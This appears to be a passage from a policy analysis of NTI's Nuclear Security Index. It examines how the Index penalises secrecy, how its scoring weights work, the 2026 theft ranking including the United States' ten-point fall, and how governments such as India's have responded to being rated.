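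Scoring silence as 0 may penalise a country whose secret rules are strict. Economist Impact's treatment of Israel shows that it accepts this possibility. It responds by letting governments describe their rules privately before the scores become final. This is a good answer for many countries, since confirming that guards hold regular exercises should do little harm. It works less well for Israel, where an official who confirmed the rules for counting plutonium would come close to acknowledging the programme. Other governments may not trust a private organisation in Washington with information about classified rules.

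Governments may also fear that publishing rules would help an attacker. NTI replies that they can publish general rules without site details. This is mostly convincing, because a thief learns little from knowing that guards must train every year. But published rules can reveal gaps. If a country's regulations do not require two people to be present in the inner areas, someone trying to recruit an insider learns that one might be enough. The risk seems modest, since many countries publish detailed rules, but a government that knows of a weakness has a reason not to publish until it has fixed the problem.

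Closed states could also complain that they lose points twice, though the direct overlap is small. They lose points when researchers cannot find their security rules, and again under the International Assurances indicator, which covers public reports, declarations of material and reviews by outsiders. In 2023 only one of that indicator's 18 possible points in the main theft ranking was specifically for publishing regulations. Most of the others were for other measures, such as inviting foreign experts.

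The complaint is stronger when aimed at the security questions themselves. The Index already has an indicator for assurance, and its scores do change. NTI reported that 11 countries with weapons-usable material scored lower on it in 2023 than in 2020, while only Belarus and the United Kingdom improved, by hosting reviews of their security. NTI could record missing security rules as unknown and penalize secrecy through this indicator instead. Readers could then more easily distinguish a country with no rule from one with no published rule, but countries with many unknowns would be hard to rank.

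A better defence of the zeros is that they give governments a reason to disclose their rules. If a secret rule scores the same as no rule, a government with good rules can raise its score by revealing them. Over time, the governments that disclose nothing should increasingly be those with few good rules to reveal, and a 0 should become better evidence of weak protection. But this happens only if governments care more about their scores than about secrecy or the trouble of replying. A government's failure to reply is poor evidence that it has something to hide, because eight of the nine nuclear-armed states did not reply in 2023, including the United States, which has detailed public rules.

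When a country publishes little, a low score is good evidence that it gives others weak assurance about its nuclear security, but much weaker evidence that its materials are poorly protected. The score is a reasonable basis for asking the government to be more open, but not for concluding that the country's plutonium is easier to steal than that of a country ranked ten places higher.

### How a corruption index treats secrecy

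The Government Defence Integrity Index, which measures corruption risk in defence ministries and armed forces, faces much the same problem. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Methodology* treats a lack of transparency and a lack of proper structures as equally significant corruption risks, so the amount of independently verifiable information directly affects the score for each question.

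This reasoning works better for corruption than for nuclear security. Secrecy creates some of the danger of corruption, because an official can steal more easily from a budget that nobody outside the ministry may read. At a nuclear site, secrecy about guards and alarms is part of the defence. Secret regulations can hide poor rules from critics who might have improved them, but they may also keep useful information from attackers. NTI therefore has a weaker case for treating secrecy as a danger in itself, and its argument about confidence is more suitable.

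The defence index also has more people check each draft. An expert assessor uses a standard scoring guide to answer 77 questions that cover more than 200 indicators. At least two other experts then review the assessment, as does Transparency International's national branch where possible. The organisation also invites the government to comment and add information, but independent reviewers read the country's scores even if the government doesn't respond. NTI's international panel, by contrast, advises mainly on the method. An outside reviewer for each nuclear-armed state could catch some of the mistakes that officials leave uncorrected, but would have no more access to classified rules.

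Transparency International Defence & Security can also leave an indicator unscored when evidence is lacking, though it does so sparingly. This avoids giving a country a low score just because researchers lack information, and would have suited Israel's accounting rules, which they believed probably existed but could not see. However, blanks can be unfair to open countries, because if an average includes only the scored questions, a government could improve its result by hiding whatever would have scored worst.

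## Calculating the scores and reading the 2026 results

After researchers settle a country's answers, a spreadsheet uses simple arithmetic to turn them into a score from 0 to 100. The scoring weights, which set how much each part of the Index counts, are a matter of judgement, and changing them can move a country several places in the ranking. The formulas and weights below come from the 2023 edition, for which NTI published a worked example. The 2026 edition may use different ones.

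### From answers to a score

The spreadsheet starts with a country's points within each indicator:

*indicator score = points earned ÷ points possible × 100*

Insider threat prevention, for example, has five questions worth a total of 11 points. Suppose a country requires background and psychological checks but not drug tests (2 points out of 3), repeats the checks every five years (2 out of 3), requires staff to report suspicious behaviour (1 out of 1), requires cameras but has no two-person rule (1 out of 2), and has no training on insider threats (0 out of 2). It earns 6 of the 11 points, so its indicator score is about 55.

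The spreadsheet then combines the indicators in each category:

*category score = sum of (indicator score × indicator's scoring weight)*

In 2023 Australia scored 100 for its small quantity of material, 100 for sites and transport, and 75 for the trend in its stock, which is the score for a stock that stays the same. These indicators had weights of 37.6, 37.6 and 24.8 percent, so Australia scored 94 for quantities and sites overall.

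Next comes a rescaling between the lowest and highest values:

*rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100*

In Australia's case the lowest value was 0 and the highest 100, so rescaling left the 94 unchanged. With other values, a country's result would depend on other countries' scores. If the lowest score were 20 and the highest 95, a country with 65 would get 60. If the worst country then improved to 35, the same country would drop to 50 without changing anything. Such a drop would fit badly with NTI's description of 0 and 100 as the lowest and highest possible scores under its criteria, so the calculations below assume that rescaling makes no difference, as in Australia's example.

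Finally, the spreadsheet combines the five categories:

*overall score = sum of (category score × category's scoring weight)*

| Category | Australia's score, 2023 | Scoring weight | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 94 | 19% | 17.9 |
| Security and control measures | 89 | 27% | 24.0 |
| Global norms | 96 | 19% | 18.2 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 100 | 19% | 19.0 |
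| Risk environment | 89 | 16% | 14.2 |
| **Overall** | | **100%** | **93** |

Australia lost about 3 of its 7 missing points on security measures. It lost nearly 2 more on the risk environment.

### What a single answer is worth

Multiplying the scoring weights gives the value of an answer. Domestic commitments account for 19 percent of the total score, and the independent regulator accounts for 41 percent of that category, so a yes to the regulator question adds 19 × 0.41, or about 7.8 points.

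| Answer | Calculation from the 2023 scoring weights | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear regulator is independent | 19 × 41% | 7.8 |
| Corruption is very rare rather than very pervasive | 16 × 25% | 4.0 |
| The rules include the latest transport guidelines rather than none | 27 × 12% | 3.2 |
| Operators must hold regular mock attacks | 27 × 20% ÷ 5 | 1.1 |
| The country has ratified the 2005 amendment | 19 × 33% ÷ 7 | 0.9 |
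| Staff must pass background checks | 27 × 18% ÷ 11 | 0.4 |
| The government publishes its regulations | 19 × 27% ÷ 18 | 0.3 |

The question about the regulator's independence is worth more than all the questions about on-site physical protection, which together carry 5.4 points. It is also worth almost eighteen times as much as the requirement for background checks, although insiders took part in nearly all the documented cases of theft or sabotage. This is partly because NTI's experts advised on weights for categories and indicators, so a question is worth less if it shares its indicator with others. The regulator's independence has its own indicator, while background checks share theirs with ten other points.

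By the same arithmetic, a government loses 27 points if it publishes nothing, tells researchers nothing and gets 0 for every question about security and control measures. It can lose another 5.1 under international assurances, the indicator that measures openness about nuclear security, though only about 0.3 of those points are for publishing regulations. A country that lost all of these points could score at most 68. It might also lose the 7.8 points for an independent regulator if outsiders couldn't establish how the regulator works.

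In practice, proxies reduce the penalty for secrecy. A secretive state whose armed forces earned the proxy's maximum of 4 out of 5 would get 4.3 of the 5.4 points for physical protection. Even so, most of the points a country loses by staying silent come from the questions about protection, and very few come from the ones about openness. NTI's argument that silence gives others less assurance can easily justify the 5.1 points lost on openness. To accept the loss of the other 27, a reader has to believe either that rules NTI can't find probably don't exist or that NTI should score countries as if they didn't.

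### Four ways to choose the scoring weights

NTI and its research partner set the standard scoring weights after discussions with the panel of experts. Anyone can change them in the published spreadsheet, which also includes three ready-made alternatives. Neutral weights count all five categories equally. Equal weights give each of the 21 indicators the same share, so a category with more indicators counts for more. The third alternative comes from principal components analysis, a statistical method.

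| Category | Expert | Neutral | Equal | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 19% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Security and control measures | 27% | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Global norms | 19% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 19% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Risk environment | 16% | 20% | 19% | 19% |

The choice of scoring weights hardly matters for Australia. Its category scores ran from 89 to 100, and if those stay fixed, no set of category scoring weights can take its total outside that range. The choice matters much more for a country with uneven category scores. A hypothetical nuclear-armed state with a huge stock of nuclear material and good public rules might score 20 for quantities and sites, 85 for security, 90 for global norms, 90 for domestic commitments and 70 for risk environment. With those scores fixed, its total would be 72 under the expert scoring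 weights, 71 under the neutral ones, 75 under the equal ones and 82 under the statistical ones.

Most of the last jump comes from quantities and sites, whose scoring weight falls from 19 percent to 3. Principal components analysis finds the combination of scores that varies most from country to country, giving large weights to scores that rise and fall together and small ones to scores that vary independently. Countries with strict published rules also tend to sign treaties and have stable governments. The size of a stock depends more on a country's history, and some countries with good rules have hundreds of tonnes. Within the category, the analysis gives 86 percent of the weight to the trend and 0 percent to the quantity of material, so a country with 500 tonnes would do no worse on quantity than one with 4 kilograms.

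That would be an odd way to measure the danger of theft, and NTI does not recommend it. NTI includes the statistical version for experts who want to study how the spreadsheet behaves, and warns that it ignores how important each indicator is. The method also assumes that differences between scores are meaningful and not mostly measurement error, which is doubtful where researchers have scored secretive states by proxy. Countries that publish little tend to get low marks on many security questions at once, and the method gives those questions more weight because their scores vary together. Under the statistical scoring weights, a country that disclosed nothing about its security would lose 40 points instead of 27.

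The expert scoring weights are more sensible, but they are still opinions, because too few thefts are on record to show whether security measures should count for 27 percent or 35. Readers can check whether a conclusion also holds under the neutral and equal versions. If a country's rank changes a lot between versions, it depends heavily on what the experts thought was important.

### Thirteenth or second

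The United States came 13th out of 32 countries in the first edition, level with Belgium. Security Magazine reported that, according to the Index, it would have ranked second if not for its large number of nuclear sites. Ignoring the number of sites is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero in the scoring, and that one change would have raised the United States eleven places.

Each of the two ranks is useful for a different purpose. A thief has more targets in a country with a hundred sites than in a country with one, and the government has more guards to train and more insiders to worry about. The penalty therefore belongs in a score meant to show where a theft is likely. But the number of sites does not measure how well a government protects each of them, and a government cannot close dozens of military bases just to raise its score. For finding which country had the strictest rules,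 the second place was more informative than the thirteenth.

The number of sites was worth about 2.7 points in the 2023 scheme. Adding 2.7 points to the latest American score would raise the United States only one place, about level with France, so the number of sites no longer explains its position. A few points change a country's rank more when other countries have similar scores. In 2026, eight points separate the two countries tied for second from the two tied for fourth, while three points separate sixth place from ninth.

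When scores are close, small mistakes can also change a country's rank. NTI corrected Norway's score in the first edition from 81 to 82, which moved it from ninth place to a tie for eighth even though nothing had changed at its facilities. Many of the questions in the table above are worth about a point or less, so one overlooked regulation could have the same effect today.

### Rescoring earlier editions

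NTI changes its questions for every edition, so a country's score could fall just because the new questions are harder. To prevent this, researchers rescore earlier editions with the new questions, using only information that would have been available at the time. They did this in 2023 for all five earlier editions, and NTI says the 2026 team did it too.

Commitments are easy to date. A government that signed up to one in 2017 gets the point in the 2018 and 2020 editions but not in earlier ones. Old regulations are harder to date. In 2023, when researchers could not tell whether a requirement had already been in force, they asked the government or, if that was not possible, made what NTI calls reasonable assumptions. A few governments contradicted their earlier replies. Researchers asked them to explain and, if they did not, relied on further research and assumptions.

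A country's past score can therefore change years later. The 2023 edition gave Australia 93. The 2026 edition gives it 92 but reports no change since 2023, because Australia's 2023 score is also 92 under the new questions. Comparing the scores in the two reports would wrongly suggest a decline. Comparisons over time are reliable only when they use the scores NTI gives within a single edition.

Rescoring also means that the new questions about plutonium and reprocessing cannot by themselves lower a country's score between 2023 and 2026. A country that was already reprocessing fuel in 2023 lost the points in both years. Mistakes about the past are a bigger danger, because a rule adopted in 2021 will look like progress since 2023 if researchers date it to 2024.

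### The 2026 theft ranking

NTI's *Findings* gives these results for the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material. The last column compares each score with the country's rescored 2023 result.

| Rank | Country | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | 92 | 0 |
| 2= | Canada | 91 | +2 |
| 2= | Switzerland | 91 | +2 |
| 4= | Netherlands | 83 | −1 |
| 4= | Norway | 83 | +1 |
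| 6 | United Kingdom | 82 | +5 |
| 7 | Germany | 81 | −5 |
| 8 | Japan | 80 | +1 |
| 9 | Italy | 79 | 0 |
| 10 | Belgium | 77 | −5 |
| 11 | Kazakhstan | 72 | 0 |
| 12 | Belarus | 70 | +7 |
| 13 | France | 69 | +2 |
| 14 | United States | 66 | −10 |
| 15 | China | 65 | +1 |
| 16 | South Africa | 61 | +2 |
| 17 | Israel | 51 | −2 |
| 18= | Pakistan | 47 | −1 |
| 18= | Russia | 47 | −7 |
| 20 | India | 37 | −2 |
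| 21 | Iran | 31 | 0 |
| 22 | North Korea | 25 | +5 |

The top ten countries are the same ten whose governments checked their draft scores in 2023. Checking probably helped them a little. But governments that expect a good score also have more reason to reply, and most of these countries would do well anyway because they have small stocks, detailed public rules and stable politics. The bottom ten include every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom. They lose points for large or growing stocks, for secrecy and in some cases for violence and corruption, and the total score does not show which of these matters most.

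Changes in a country's score are often easier to explain than its rank. Germany and Belgium each fell five points, and NTI lists both among the six countries whose stocks of highly enriched uranium grew after 2023. Under the 2023 scoring weights, a country loses 3.5 points when its stock goes from steady to growing, and 4.7 when it goes from shrinking to growing. That could explain most of both falls. Belgium also began requiring cybersecurity tests during this period, but such a requirement earned only about half a point in 2023, or one point if the tests had to be annual.

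France's score rose by two points even though NTI reports that the country has accumulated 32,900 kilograms of civil plutonium since 2020, enough for more than 4,000 weapons. A country whose stock is already growing loses no more points on the trend if the stock grows faster. France has also strengthened its rules on realistic tests and mock attacks since 2020, so its score could rise even as the amount of plutonium that could be stolen grew.

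Belarus made the largest gain, seven points. It attended a review conference as an observer in 2022 and has since ratified the 2005 amendment. Ratification alone was worth 0.9 points in 2023, and laws to carry out the amendment could add as many as 4.2 more. Ratification and these laws may therefore account for much of the gain, without any visible change at a Belarusian site.

Russia's seven-point fall continues a decline that began in 2020. NTI attributes the fall mainly to the suspension of international cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material. It estimates that Russia has produced 4,000 kilograms since the 2023 edition, enough for more than 300 weapons. This is evidence about Russia's stock and its willingness to work with others, but it is little help in judging whether guards at Russian storage sites are less alert than they were three years ago.

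### Missing rules on insiders and cyber attacks

NTI's main findings on staff and computers are counts of countries that have a given requirement. The first four rows below cover the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities, and the other rows cover the 48 with facilities.

| Requirement | Countries and areas that have it, according to NTI |
|---|---|
| Staff must report suspicious activity | 26 of 50 |
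| Staff must have training on both insider and cyber threats | 22 of 50 |
| Vetting must include background, drug and psychological checks | 20 of 50 |
| Operators must assess security culture | 14 of 50 |
| Facilities must have basic protection against cyber attacks | 39 of 48 |
| Operators must test cybersecurity | 29 of 48 |
| Staff who use digital systems must have cybersecurity training | 19 of 48 |
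| Protection must reflect what each system does, how likely an attack on it is and how bad the result would be | 14 of 48 |
| Cybersecurity must start during construction, to deal with risks from suppliers | 11 of 48 |

Cybersecurity rules have improved faster than rules about staff. Six countries have introduced cybersecurity tests since 2023, and the number of countries that match protection to the function of each system rose from 11 to 14. Over the same period, no country introduced a duty to report suspicious activity, and only Canada, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan improved their vetting rules. Seven countries do not require operators to screen staff before hiring them: Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco and South Africa.

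As with the scores, "no requirement found" does not mean that the seven countries fail to vet their reactor guards. A plant in Kazakhstan, for example, may vet every new guard because its managers think it sensible. The lack of a known legal duty is still a weakness, since managers may cut voluntary checks when money is short.

NTI's wording sometimes blurs the difference between having no requirement and having no known requirement. NTI states that India, Israel and North Korea do not require operators to keep an inventory of their material. But in 2023 its research partner believed that Israel probably had accounting rules. Unless the 2026 researchers learned something new, "no known requirement" would be more accurate.

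The wording can also mislead readers in the opposite direction, by presenting rules as practice. According to the same findings, 33 of the 50 countries and areas "conduct" joint exercises between on-site guards and outside forces, and 21 do so every year. But the question in the Index is whether the rules require such exercises, and the researchers answered it mostly by reading regulations. Some of the 33 may have a rule and not follow it, and some of the other 17 may hold exercises without one.

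The counts are a poor guide to which plant an insider could most easily steal from, but they are more useful for deciding what to ask governments to change. A legislature can require staff to report suspicious behaviour whether or not they already do, and the Index will record the new rule if it is public.

### Why the United States fell ten points

The United States' score had a record fall, from a rescored 76 in 2023 to 66. The 76 would have ranked the country 11th in the rescored 2023 results, and Kazakhstan, Belarus and France have since moved ahead of it.

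NTI says the main cause of the American decline is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has become less independent. It blames three executive orders that President Donald Trump's administration issued in 2025, and says they also undermined accepted principles of security culture. The country lost further points because international cooperation was suspended. NTI also mentions growing stocks in its summary of the American and Russian declines, but its list of countries with more highly enriched uranium includes Russia and not the United States.

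Under the 2023 scoring weights, a change from yes to no on the regulator's independence lowers a country's score by 7.8 points, leaving about 2.2 points of the decline to other causes. One point for security culture was worth about 0.7 points of the overall score, and so was one voluntary commitment, unless the country had more commitments than it needed for its score. Losing one point for culture and two commitments would therefore bring the total decline to 9.9 points. This combination is only an illustration, but it is consistent with NTI's account of which cause was the largest.

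The 7.8-point figure may be slightly different in 2026, because NTI has begun to give credit for institutions that support regulators, such as training centres and cybersecurity research centres, and the new questions may have taken some of the regulator's share of the score. If every indicator in the 2023 scheme had counted equally, the same answer would have lowered the score by only 4.8 points. In the 2023 sabotage ranking, it would have lowered the score by about 9.7. Adding 7.8 points back would give the United States a score of 74 and return it to 11th place, so this one answer is probably enough to explain its lower rank.

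That answer is also among the hardest in the Index to settle, because independence comes in degrees. A regulator may have to send its draft rules to the White House and still decide for itself whether a particular plant has enough guards. The scale has no middle value for such a case. *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) takes a more favourable view and says the commission has modernised licensing quickly while working to preserve its independence. This does not refute NTI's answer, since a commission that has to work to preserve its independence is evidently under pressure. But it suggests that a fair observer might have chosen half marks if the Index had offered them.

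The fall reflects NTI's judgement that politicians can now influence the NRC, which writes and enforces many American security rules. It does not show that any site weakened its physical protection between 2023 and 2026. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains that the agency's security inspections cover commercial power reactors and the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material. The NRC does not oversee most of the material that puts the United States in the theft ranking, because most American plutonium and highly enriched uranium belongs to the weapons programme, and the Department of Energy and the armed forces protect it under their own rules. A less independent NRC is therefore a more direct concern for reactors than for the bomb material in the weapons complex.

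For the sites that the NRC does oversee, its inspection results are more direct evidence about the guards than anything in the Index. The 64 findings of 2025, most of them very minor, do not suggest that security has collapsed. But the NRC's independence is in question, and it changed how it inspects during the same period, so the findings are less reassuring than they would have been a few years ago.

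Decisions that the NRC made or proposed in 2026 are better evidence of a threat to physical protection. In April the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) reported that the NRC would phase out the mock attacks it leads every three years at each operating power reactor. Congress had ordered the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In June the NRC proposed a 250-page revision of its security rules, in response to an executive order of May 2025 that called for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026),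 published in September, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, likens the commission's approach to the one it had before the 2001 attacks.

The Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC, and a proposed rule has not changed anything at a plant. But decisions like these are why a regulator's independence matters for security. If owners can persuade politicians that guards cost too much, and politicians can direct the regulator, the regulator may weaken its requirements. The lower score makes most sense as a warning of that risk, before any effect on plant security is visible.

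The effect might hardly show in the Index when it came. If the NRC stopped leading mock attacks but still required owners to hold their own, the United States could keep its point for these exercises, although guards would no longer face an attack designed by someone outside the company that pays them.

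## How governments have responded to being rated

Governments have responded to the Index in four main ways. Some publicise a good score, some work with NTI, some reject the rating, and many say nothing. A government can do more than one of these. What it says about the Index is a poor guide to whether it will change its rules.

### Publicising a good score

Finland topped the first sabotage ranking in 2016, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2* reported. According to NTI, the Finnish government touted its scores in its progress report to that year's Nuclear Security Summit and called for "continuous improvement" of its own system. Governments write these reports for each other, so Finland evidently expected other governments to take a private organisation's rating seriously.

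In September 2026 the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates announced on social media that the country had risen to fourth in the world for protecting nuclear facilities. The UAE tied with Australia, behind Finland, Canada and Switzerland, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE among global leaders in nuclear security progress*. Hamad Al Kaabi, the regulator's director-general, said the results reflected a long-term commitment to nuclear security.

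The United Arab Emirates rose from joint 18th in NTI's *United Arab Emirates* (2020) to fourth, as reported in The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026). Some of the rise probably comes from new rules, since NTI names the Emirates among four countries that have improved their vetting rules since 2023. But the questions changed between the two editions, so the ranks are not strictly comparable. NTI mostly judged national rules and commitments, though readers could conclude from The National's headline that it had judged the guards and fences at the Barakah plant.

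Countries without a high rank can still publicise their improvement. In July 2020, Pakistan's ambassador to Washington, Asad Majeed Khan, welcomed NTI's description of Pakistan as the most improved country (Daily Times, *Pakistan declared most improved country in nuclear security*).

### Working with NTI

About half of the governments NTI approached in 2023 checked their draft scores. Britain went further in 2026, when its Department for Energy Security and Net Zero co-hosted the launch of the new edition in Vienna, during the IAEA's General Conference. NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* lists a British official among the speakers, along with the head of Senegal's nuclear safety authority and the chairman of Jordan's atomic energy commission.

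When a government helps launch the Index, officials elsewhere can more easily take it seriously. But the United Kingdom's score rose five points in the edition it helped launch, which makes NTI's independence harder to demonstrate. There is no sign that the launch support and the higher score were connected, and NTI's research partner proposes the scores, but a government whose score fell could easily suggest that they were.

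### India's rejection

The first edition ranked India 28th out of 32 countries. On 17 January 2012, six days after it came out, a journalist asked India's foreign secretary, Ranjan Mathai, about the ranking (*Foreign Secretary's media interaction*, Ministry of External Affairs, 2012). Mathai said the government did not share NTI's conclusions, called the methodology "faulty" and some of the information "somewhat unreliable", and accused NTI of assuming that "if something is transparent it is automatically secure". He also said NTI had taken too little account of India's three-stage energy programme, which uses fissile material as reactor fuel.

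The government repeated most of this in May 2012, when a member of parliament asked about the ranking. Its written reply, in Lok Sabha's *Security of Nuclear Materials* (2012), acknowledges that NTI had called for a truly independent regulator and better rules on transport, but does not answer either point. It lists the treaties India had joined and a pledge of $1 million to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund. The Index gave points for both, so the government was disputing NTI's method while relying on some of the evidence that NTI had used.

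Indian officials have since attacked Western rankings more generally. In Dawn's *India to push back against agenda-driven global ranking firms*, Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, called rankings on subjects such as governance and press freedom "neo-colonial". He was not discussing nuclear security, but he and Aakanksha Arora also examined the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit, which did NTI's research until 2020. According to The Tribune, they called the methods of such think tanks subjective and recommended that Indian think tanks produce their own indices.

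### The critics' complaints and NTI's replies

The most detailed criticism comes from commentators rather than officials. In *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security* (2012), Sastry and Nayan continued an argument they had begun with NTI that January. Both worked at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, and their paper carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Indian government's views.

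Critics of the index argue that a lack of data about a country does not show a lack of security, and that NTI should have put countries with too little data in a separate group. NTI replied that its research partner had relied on public sources such as regulations and IAEA data, and pointed out that India was among the countries that had not answered its questions.

Sastry and Nayan add that Indian representatives had described India's regulatory system at international meetings, including an IAEA symposium in Vienna in 2009. If those talks set out binding rules, the index's researchers missed public evidence, which would be a more serious failing than not knowing India's secrets.

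The charge of Western bias is partly about which organisations earn a country points. In 2012 a country got one point for belonging to the IAEA and one for joining the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop shipments of materials for weapons of mass destruction. Sastry and Nayan feared that a government could ignore the two main treaties on nuclear security, join Western initiatives and score higher. NTI replied that treaties had twice the scoring weight of voluntary initiatives. This mostly answers the concern, since a country with full marks for initiatives and none for treaties would earn half as much as a country with the opposite marks. But it does not explain why joining the American initiative should earn as many points as joining the IAEA.

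NTI had an even weaker answer about the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which promotes good security practice. Countries got a point for contributing funds to it. NTI replied that it had helped to found the institute and believed in its mission. The institute may well deserve support, but NTI's reply confirms the conflict of interest.

Critics also object to the penalty for large stocks and many sites. Sastry and Nayan say it treats a country's capacity for security as fixed, although a government that builds more sites can also protect them. Prabhu notes in *How To Read the NTI's Nuclear Materials Security Index* (2014) that India's nuclear submarines run on uranium enriched to 40 percent, so India could not score well on quantities without giving up the fleet. NTI says in *Global Nuclear Security Gains* that eliminating material is "the most significant step a country can take" to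 keep it from terrorists. As with the many American sites, this justifies the penalty only if the index measures danger.

India would have ranked low even if NTI had ignored its stock. In the 2014 edition, according to Prabhu, it came last of 25 countries on security and control measures and 23rd on domestic commitments. Prabhu, who is sympathetic to many of India's objections, also points out that in 2012 the country's own Comptroller and Auditor General criticised its security measures and the lack of an independent regulator.

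Prabhu argues that a state can stay outside a treaty and still behave more responsibly than some of its members. NTI's double scoring weight for treaties rests on the expectation that binding commitments usually make good conduct more likely. Both can be true, because a treaty may improve conduct on average even if membership reveals little about a particular country. The Indian government cannot easily make this complaint, since it cites its own treaty memberships as evidence of good security.

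In 2012, Sastry and Nayan objected that the Index ignored dirty bombs. NTI replied that these call for "a substantially different set of security requirements". The objection is much weaker now, because NTI has reviewed the security of radioactive sources separately since 2020.

### Saying nothing

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states did not check NTI's drafts about them in 2023. This does not establish that Israel, China or Russia has never responded in public, because a government that ignores NTI's researchers may still comment elsewhere, as India did in 2012.

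A brief search found no official American response to the record ten-point fall in 2026. One may exist, but the fall does not seem to have prompted a prominent rebuttal like Mathai's.

Governments have also avoided discussing the index when they met. Negotiators from 49 countries gathered in New Delhi on 16 and 17 January 2012 to prepare for the Seoul summit, days after NTI published the first edition, and Mathai said afterwards that nobody had mentioned the index. Frontline's *Summit fatigue* notes that low-ranked countries such as India would have had good reason to object to any mention of it. Mathai commented on the ranking only because a journalist asked.

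### How rankings put pressure on officials

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons study global performance indicators, their term for public ratings that compare states and are meant to change their behavior. They describe three ways a rating can influence a state. Voters and campaigners can use it against their government, officials may worry about their own reputations, and foreign governments or investors may treat the country differently.

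The responses to the Index show traces of all three. An Indian member of parliament made the government explain the country's rank, and the Emirati regulator clearly valued the recognition. The journalist who questioned Mathai said the ranking had caused a debate in Australia about whether to sell uranium to India. IDSA's *How Accurate is the NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index?*, the earlier critique by Sastry and Nayan, says that media reports forced officials in some countries to take a stand. But it is much harder to get a government to change a rule than to get an official to respond.

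In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the U.S. State Department's annual report on trafficking covered them, and also when the department put them on a watch list. The State Department has far more leverage than NTI, though, because American law allows the government to restrict aid to countries with the worst grade.

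*The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Rush Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, found that governments had changed business regulations in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. India, which had dismissed NTI's ranking, ran a campaign across several ministries to climb the World Bank's, presumably because it thought investors were paying attention. NTI's ranking probably offers little such incentive, since few investors would choose a country for how it vets guards at a plutonium store.

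Critics of such rankings warn that officials will improve whatever earns points and neglect the rest. The World Bank's ranking of business rules covered only Delhi and Mumbai in India, so a reform confined to those two cities could raise India's rank. The bank ended the ranking in 2021 after reviews found irregularities in the data for four countries, including China. Governments that care about a rating have a reason to pressure the people who produce it, as well as a reason to reform.

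### Whether the Index changed what governments did

NTI says the Index helped to shape the agenda of the Nuclear Security Summits and "continues to spur countries to enhance nuclear security". The claim about the summits is doubtful for Seoul in 2012 because, according to Mathai, discussion of the draft communiqué was already very advanced when negotiators met in New Delhi, less than a week after the first edition came out. NTI had more time to influence the 2014 and 2016 summits.

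The largest change came between the first two editions, when Ukraine and six other countries gave up all or most of their material. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear materials threat* reported that this cut the number of countries with appreciable amounts by almost a quarter. But the Index probably had little to do with it. Nineteen countries and Taiwan had given up their material in the two decades before the first edition, mostly with the help of an American programme that returned uranium to the United States and Russia. Ukraine's president had promised at the first summit in April 2010, before the Index existed, to give up the country's highly enriched uranium.

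The pace increased from about one country a year to more than three. The summits are a more likely reason than the Index, because they gave leaders a deadline for showing results, while the American programme provided practical help. The Index may have added some recognition for governments that kept their promises.

Pakistan's new rules are a more plausible case of influence. Its score for security and control measures rose by 8 points in 2014, 2 in 2016, 6 in 2018 and 25 in 2020, according to Daily Times. Under the 2023 scoring weights, the 2020 gain would add almost 7 points to the total score. NTI's *Progress on Global Nuclear Security Has Slowed Significantly* attributes that year's improvement to new regulations on physical protection and cybersecurity, better measures against insider threats and other steps. The Index covers these subjects, and the largest gain came four years after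 the last Nuclear Security Summit.

But Pakistan had other reasons to strengthen its rules. It passed an export control law in response to UN Resolution 1540 in 2004, eight years before the first Index, according to Arab News' *While celebrating Nuclear Security Index improvement, Pakistan needs to act cautiously*. It also sent the UN committee a report on further measures in April 2020. A regulator following IAEA guidance would probably adopt many of the rules that NTI looks for, even without reading the Index. The ambassador's welcome shows that the government liked the result, but the government may not have written the rules to get it.

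India's score also rose, although its government rejected the index's method. India gained only one point in the 2014 edition, according to The Express Tribune's *2014 report*, but in 2016 it was among the most improved nuclear-armed states. Work for the earlier Nuclear Security Summits or pressure from India's own auditor might explain the 2016 gain. At the last summit, Modi committed to further steps, which Belfer Center's *India and Nuclear Security Summit* describes as concrete, but these cannot explain the gain because NTI had already published its scores.

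Progress slowed after the summits ended in 2016, even though the Index continued, which is rough evidence that the rating was not the main cause of earlier progress. The Index put 54 countries at higher risk of theft or sabotage in 2018 than in 2016, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Waste* (2018), though some of that reflected political unrest rather than weaker rules. NTI (2020) reported that fewer countries were improving in all three rankings. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, and NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* lists eight that had increased their stocks, including the United Kingdom.

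This suggests that the summits mattered more than the Index, but international relations were also getting worse, and many countries may already have taken the easier steps. Even together, the summits and the Index achieved little on some of the most important subjects. NTI's *As Final Head of State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches* reports no improvement between 2014 and 2016 in physical protection, control and accounting, insider threat prevention, transport or response.

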